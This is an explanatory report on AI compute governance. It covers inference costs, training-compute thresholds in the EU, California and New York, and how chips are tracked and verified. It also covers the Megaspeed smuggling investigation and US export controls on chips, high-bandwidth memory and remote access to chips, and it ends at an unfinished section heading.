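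*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on earlier ones. For five agents, the law gives a maximum speed-up of 3.6 when the agents can share out 90% of the work, 1.7 at 50% and 1.2 at 20%. The measured speed-ups were also larger when agents could share out more of the work. On the most divisible tasks, teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the maximum, while those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. In these tests, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. When agents chose their own, they also made conflicting changes and spent effort on coordination.

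Amdahl's law applies to a single task with a fixed amount of work. Copies that serve different customers don't have to wait for one another, so Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much. Extra copies can also expand a task, for instance by testing 100 designs instead of 10. How much AI agents could speed up AI research therefore depends partly on how much of that research must be done in sequence.

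### Why long reasoning needs so much memory

While a model writes, it stores a record of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. Engineers call this record the key-value cache. In every layer, each token leaves behind a key, which later tokens use to judge whether it is relevant, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. The memory needed for each token is

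2 × layers × key-value heads × width × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that work side by side, and the width is how many numbers each key or value contains. A model with 126 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, needs 516,096 bytes per token, or about 0.5 megabytes. A context of 131,072 tokens then takes about 68 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so one conversation of that length would nearly fill it, even without the model's parameters.

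The chip also has to read the cache again for every new token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading a 68-gigabyte cache takes about 20 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 50 tokens a second. Batching helps less here, because each conversation has its own cache. Parallel attempts at one question can share the cache for the question, but each needs more memory for its own reasoning.

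Better algorithms can reduce the memory needed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache and uses 8-bit numbers, so it stores 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, about a fifteenth as much per token as in the example above. But the compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to compare each new token with earlier ones.

Even with this saving, long contexts greatly reduce how many tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated the output of Kimi K2.6 if it ran on all the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the end of 2025. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, a 40-fold drop for requests 16 times longer.

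With newer hardware, the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. A regulator who measured only operations per second would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If a weaker model can match a stronger one by working longer, its developer can save training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the exchange rates from experiments with board games, programming problems and language models:

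| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or skills | about 10× | 10 to 100× |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | about 100× | 100 to 1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many possible attempts | 1,000 to 10,000× | 100,000 to 1,000,000× |

The largest savings had been observed only in programming and formal mathematics. Combining methods could save more than using any one alone, but usually less than you would expect from their separate savings, because methods that work in similar ways overlap.

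Their estimates predate reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla's data from recent models give a similar rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ only 14-fold. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups had the usual balance of parameters and training text, the less-trained models would be about a third of the size and would use only four or five times as much compute to reach the same score.

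OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, which allows a cleaner comparison. It used about nine times as much compute to train the larger model, which scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. On some of the hardest tasks, extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training.

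### Do rules based on training compute still work?

Several laws identify potentially dangerous models by their training compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that inference scaling weakens this approach because a model below the legal threshold could perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^27. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that if good performance requires 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. A new model would then affect fewer tasks at first, and anyone who stole it would still have to pay to run it.

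Ord's example assumes a plausible exchange rate between training and inference compute, but Villalobos and Atkinson found thousandfold savings only where answers were easy to check. For most tasks, extra inference seems to make up for a tenfold to hundredfold difference in training. That can still carry a model past a threshold, so regulators who test models need to allow them large inference budgets. But Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget, which suggests that thresholds still identify the most capable models. He did this work in a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement built on compute thresholds. His data also don't separate training compute from other advantages of the companies that can afford it. Ord doesn't call for abandoning thresholds either. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging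 view in the governance literature that thresholds are useful for a first screening but that rules for inference are also needed.

Developers can also use inference to train better models. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played games against itself, searching through thousands of positions before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it. Ord suggests that developers could improve language models in a similar way, by training them to answer immediately where they previously needed long reasoning, but is not certain that this would work. Ruiloba Portilla found that the falling cost of inference makes the method more practical, but could not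 tell whether any company was using it. Compute used this way counts towards the European Union's training threshold, but the law requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market.

Whether heavy inference needs many chips depends on the number of answers. In Ord's example, a balanced model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, each answer takes about 76 minutes of one H100's time, if the chip runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed. At the same speed, the main uses would require:

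| Use | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Training a 10^27 FLOP model in 100 days | 290,000 |
| Giving a million heavy-inference answers a day | 53,000 |
| Giving 1,000 heavy-inference answers in one day | 53 |

In practice, inference often runs at a lower share of the chip's speed because the chip has to wait for data from memory, so the last two figures could be several times higher. Even so, a group that needs only a few very good answers, such as help with designing a weapon, could get them from a cluster small enough to escape notice, and limits on chips would do little to stop it.

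Limits on chips affect companies more if they want to offer heavy inference to millions of people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that inference took about half of its compute that year. Ord points out that inference is easier than training to spread over many sites and providers, which makes it harder to monitor. He expects export controls on chips to become less effective too, but this is less convincing for large services, because they need just as many chips when the work is spread out.

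The number of chips needed will fall as models and hardware improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given capability drops quickly, and Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls 73-fold a year. Such estimates vary widely, and prices can fall for reasons other than needing fewer chips. But if the number of chips fell even tenfold a year, the service in the table that needs 53,000 H100s would need 530 two years later.

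## How well can outsiders see computing power and its use?

Limits on computing power work only if someone outside the company can check them. Customs officers need to know where exported chips end up, and a regulator who restricts large training runs needs to know when one is under way. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on the four properties behind their case for governing it: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and skilled staff no higher than medium on any of the four.

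### The four properties

Large AI clusters are easy to detect because of their size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a data centre can cover several football fields and needs permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of over 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The largest sites now need more than a gigawatt, which makes them even harder to hide. An owner could try to hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial building, although as of 2024 nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer.

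Small clusters are much harder to notice. A thousand H100s need under 2 megawatts including cooling, no more than many factories use. Training spread over many small sites would therefore be less visible to outsiders. In response, researchers have proposed reporting rules based on memory as well as speed.

Compute can be measured because anyone with access to a data centre can count the chips, and their makers publish their speed, memory and bandwidth. The count limits how much computing the site can do in a given time. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 145 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector who knows the count can rule out a run of that size in three months. The count doesn't show whether the chips are in use or idle.

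Whoever holds a chip can exclude any user by disconnecting them. A government can exclude users only if its laws apply to the holder. The United States has barred Chinese companies from buying its most advanced chips since 2022, but they could still rent those chips in other countries. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* quotes Representative Michael Lawler telling Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. A Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

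The supply chain is still concentrated, though less so in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90% in 2020 and Nvidia's share of data-centre processor design at over 90%. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Google now deploys its own processors in very large numbers, so Nvidia's sales alone no longer give a full count of processors. But few companies make the processors and the memory they use, so an observer can still estimate the world total from those companies' accounts, except for chips that China designs and makes for itself.

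### What public observers can find

A regulator may want to know where the chips are, who controls them, whether they are being used to train or run models, and what is being trained. Each is harder to find out than the one before.

Outsiders are best at finding out where computing power is located. Epoch AI maps the largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and power records. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment visible in satellite images gives a rough idea of a building's power. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1.1 gigawatts, and an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment needs up to 1,700 watts. This gives about 650,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 700,000 H100-equivalents. But an observer who doesn't know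 the type of chip can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because chips twice as energy-efficient as the H100 would give the same site the computing power of 1.3 million H100s.

A chipmaker's revenue shows roughly how many chips it has sold but not where they are. Epoch AI combines sales records with other information about customers to estimate how much computing power companies such as OpenAI use.

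These methods miss a large part of the total. In their 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues listed about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these made up only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Companies often announce their largest sites, so the missing sites are probably more often small or medium-sized.

A government can learn more than a research institute, but Malaysia's experience suggests that it too may not know what the computers inside a data centre are used for. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Some of this power serves social media and online shopping, so the total does not show how much AI computing the country has.

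His ministry knew much less about who was using the data centres. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at the investment bank MBSB, said operators had never had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some are colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. They may not know who ultimately uses the chips, because their customers may rent the chips to others.

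Malaysia plans to require data centres to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) links the plan to renewed scrutiny of whether companies use the country to get around American restrictions. The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The import reports would cover only chips subject to American export controls, so the authorities would still lack a complete count of AI chips in the country.

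### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate can show that smuggling matters, but its range is too wide to show how much computing power China gained.

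Criminal cases give more detail about individual shipments, usually long after they took place. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The investigation of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, has lasted more than two years. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises the allegations, which the New York Times published in 2025. Megaspeed grew out of the Singapore branch of a Chinese gaming and cloud company in 2023 and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. It then allegedly sent them on to China or let Chinese companies use them. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any Chinese ties.

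NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that American officials had earlier noticed suspicious activity during checks for diverted chips, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

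By late November 2026 the public still did not know whether any chips had gone to China. Singapore's police had looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and might have gone elsewhere from there. They did not find enough evidence of an offence, but investigations of Megaspeed and six people continued. Malaysia was working with its customs service to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had re-exported chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

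The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist that month, saying they had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The blacklisting reflects the Commerce Department's view, not a court's finding. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and in December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China. It has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to WSVN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*.

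The case also includes an allegation about chips that never left Malaysia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it provided only space, power, cooling and connections. If the report about Alibaba is right, a check of the chips' location would have found nothing wrong, and only information about the customers would have revealed the arrangement.

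### Telling training from inference

A cloud company knows more about its customers' work than a satellite can show, even without reading their data. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that operators can see how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they run and how much internet traffic goes in and out. A cluster that answers questions from the public has constant traffic, while one used for training usually reads its data from local storage, so it can run for weeks with little outside traffic.

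Newer ways of using models make this distinction less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference done for training. A company whose AI agents write code for its own researchers is running a model, but little of that work needs to cross the public internet. Many companies also use the same chips for training and inference at different times. An operator can still notice an unusually large job, but traffic alone may not show whether it is training or inference.

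Finding out what is being trained is harder still. An operator who knows the type of chip and the hours of use can calculate the most compute a job could have used, which is enough to identify possible violations of a training compute threshold. But this calculation does not show what data the customer used or what the model can do. Some powerful models also take too little compute to stand out. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute for a model like GPT-4.

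To learn more, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation or some way of inspecting the work itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that such monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets. Data-centre owners would also have to distinguish AI work from the other work that most of their computers do. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with identity checks on direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing, which would hardly affect ordinary users.

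### Which checks exist?

Governments and companies already use some of the proposed checks, while others are still at the research stage. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Check | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Large sites and their approximate power | In use |
| Inspections | Whether known chips are still in place | In use by Nvidia and in some investigations |
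| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Running on some Nvidia processors |
| Customer reporting | Who rents the chips | Required in some cases since November 2026 |
| International chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Proposed |
| Workload verification | What a developer is training | Mostly research |

A registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, and owners would update the entry whenever they sold or moved the chip. The registry would make inspections much more useful, because inspectors would know what they should find. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a better than 99% chance of finding that at least one is missing. This check would not detect chips that were never registered.

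Such an inspection also depends on surprise, since a company with enough notice could borrow chips to fill the gaps or remove ones that should not be there. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the main American bill on tracking chips on this point. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 mentions "periodic" audits, which need not be random or come at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the criticism. That version also allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip.

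#### Checking a chip's location

The time a chip takes to answer a signal can help to prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply does not prove that someone has moved it.

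Nvidia now offers software called Fleet Intelligence that uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also describes a feature called attestation, which uses cryptography to check a processor's integrity. This check also matters for verifying location, because the reply to a signal is useful only if it comes from the right chip.

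On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The system is still small. Nvidia's two most advanced models alone accounted for 3.4 million chips at the end of 2025, about 34 times as many as the software monitors.

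Its effect on smuggling is also unknown. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. The article also points out that the number of processors covered does not measure how well the software detects diversion. A smuggler is unlikely to install the software voluntarily, so much of its effect depends on what Nvidia does when a chip stops reporting.

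The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism to track advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

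Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether location tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, although tracking cooperative customers is easier than tracking people who want to hide their chips.

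By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep the measure in the final version, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

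Even then, the checks would take time, because the text from March gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the first requirement. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might take about four years, because the department would have two years to study them and another two to require them.

Other countries may not welcome chips that send information to an American company. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors, according to The Decoder. Nvidia denies that they do, and software experts have told Reuters that a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security. Buyers who doubt these assurances have a reason to prefer another supplier's chips.

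#### Checking what a developer trains

None of these checks would show what a developer is training, but Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could later compare the two and repeat part of the calculation to see whether the declared data and method produced those parameters. They would not have to watch every chip all the time, but they would need to know where all the chips were, since a developer could train a secret model on unregistered ones.

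Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out a broader scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), designed for sites with thousands of advanced chips. It has six layers:

- One layer uses security features inside the chips.
- Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips.
- Three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers.

The layers are combined so that a country that defeats one must still defeat the others. If each layer had an even chance of detecting a violation and they worked independently, at least one of the six would detect it 98% of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, because many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested against a determined opponent. The layers may also fail together, for instance if a secret data centre has none of the monitoring devices and employs only people unlikely to report it.

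## Which limits on chips, memory and training runs are in force, and what have they done?

No law in the United States or the European Union caps the size of a training run. Several laws use training compute to determine which developers have extra duties, such as testing a model or reporting accidents. American export controls deny advanced chips and memory to some buyers.

### Duties for developers of large models

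The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which about 2,900 H100s could perform in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model does not carry this risk, and the Commission can impose the duties for systemic-risk models on a model trained with less computation.

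California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and single out developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table also includes Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | In force since August 2025 |
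| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar, but with more detailed safety frameworks and 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US order 14110 | 10^26 | Tell the federal government about training runs and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

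New York's legislature first passed a bill that prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislators removed this provision in negotiations. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large developer" category.

The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue. But under such a test, a well-funded company with no sales yet could train a very large model and escape those duties.

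Under these laws, a developer that meets all these duties may train a model of any size. The largest data centre could already support a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 40 times the American thresholds.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

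TPP = 2 × M × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 does about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many steps, so the TPP is the same.

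The 2022 rule covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections. Chinese companies could legally buy it for about seven months in 2023.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. As Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, the new rule dropped the test of connection speed and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

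The 2023 rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the license requirement still applied to these subsidiaries wherever they were located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer questions, so the H20 was much closer to the H100 at this task than it was in TPP. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant them.

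### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, that month's rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The technical test is memory bandwidth density, a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. The H100's five stacks have a total bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, or 670 each. If a stack covers about 110 square millimetres, its density is about 6, three times the limit.

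A designer could try to make up for slower memory by using more of it, but fitting enough of it close to a processor is difficult. At the legal limit, matching the H100's bandwidth would take about 1,675 square millimetres of memory, roughly twice the area of the H100's processor.

The rules for finished chips cover memory already mounted beside a processor. The control on separate memory stacks therefore mainly affects Chinese companies, such as Huawei, that design their own AI chips and need a memory supplier.

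### The Diffusion Rule and the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the main exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries and partners could have imported chips without individual permission. Many other countries would have had a national cap, below which BIS would normally have approved sales. A single buyer could also have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

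The same rule created the first American export control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, citing burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). That December, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 in return for a share of the revenue. The H200 has about 40% more memory bandwidth than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than three times the limit of 4,800.

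BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January and changed how BIS handles applications for sales of the chips it covers to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse them, but now judges each one separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. Sellers must also show that the sales will not use factory capacity needed for American orders, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

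Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on the government's failure to define the harm it wanted to prevent. Without a definition, they argue, a debate about security easily becomes a negotiation about commercial interests. This explains why the limits were easy to change, though a new president in January 2025 would probably have changed some of them anyway.

### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could usually rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

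BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this practice. BIS issued the interim rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to a large amount of computing power.

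The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed a buyer to import without a licence. TPP doesn't measure memory, so a Chinese company could rent 760 H200s under the same limit and get more inference from them than from H100s.

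Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting the chips between sites.
- An operator needs a licence if it starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive.
- If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must assume that the sale needs a licence.
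- The limit includes chips that a customer from another country uses to train models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until mid-February 2027. BIS will consider each application separately.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers chips more likely to reach prohibited buyers from these countries than from most others. Buyers based in the United States, or with an American parent company, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, but the limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to them.

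Renting the chips to Chinese companies needs no licence if they use them only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows. This exemption could be hard to police, because the chips can also train language models. The limit also does not apply to data centres in the United States, so for now a Chinese company can apparently rent the same chips there.

The new limit on data centres also doesn't cover memory sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The 2024 control still applies to that memory.

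The interim rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Repealing that control made no practical difference at the time because BIS had never enforced it. But American export law now has no licence requirement specifically for the weights of advanced AI models, while its restrictions on the chips that run them have become stricter.

A court might narrow the rule. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. The House has passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

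BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had understood the rule differently, so past contracts could lead to disputes too.

### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. In April it had put the share at more than a third. It changed its model between the two estimates, so the drop does not show that Chinese companies were renting less.

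Rented chips matter more for training large models, because they are in much bigger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, though it calls its numbers illustrative. These figures imply a total of around 3.6 million for frontier training and perhaps 6 million for all AI work. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

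The rented chips are also concentrated in a few places. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk found that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes the rule easier to enforce at first, although Chinese companies could later spread their rentals among smaller operators.

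The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000, with a very wide range. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, far more than the $2 billion reported in 2025. The total includes chips it may have rented out legally, so it does not show how many went to China.

Chips made in China are the main alternative to American ones, and memory appears to limit their supply. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. When the research firm TechInsights took one apart in 2025, it found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Under the 2024 control, Huawei has to rely on existing stocks, smuggling or Chinese suppliers.

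Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own version. If they succeed, the export control on this memory will become much less effective. Besides designing the memory, the companies need to produce millions of stacks with few defects.

### Have the controls held China back?

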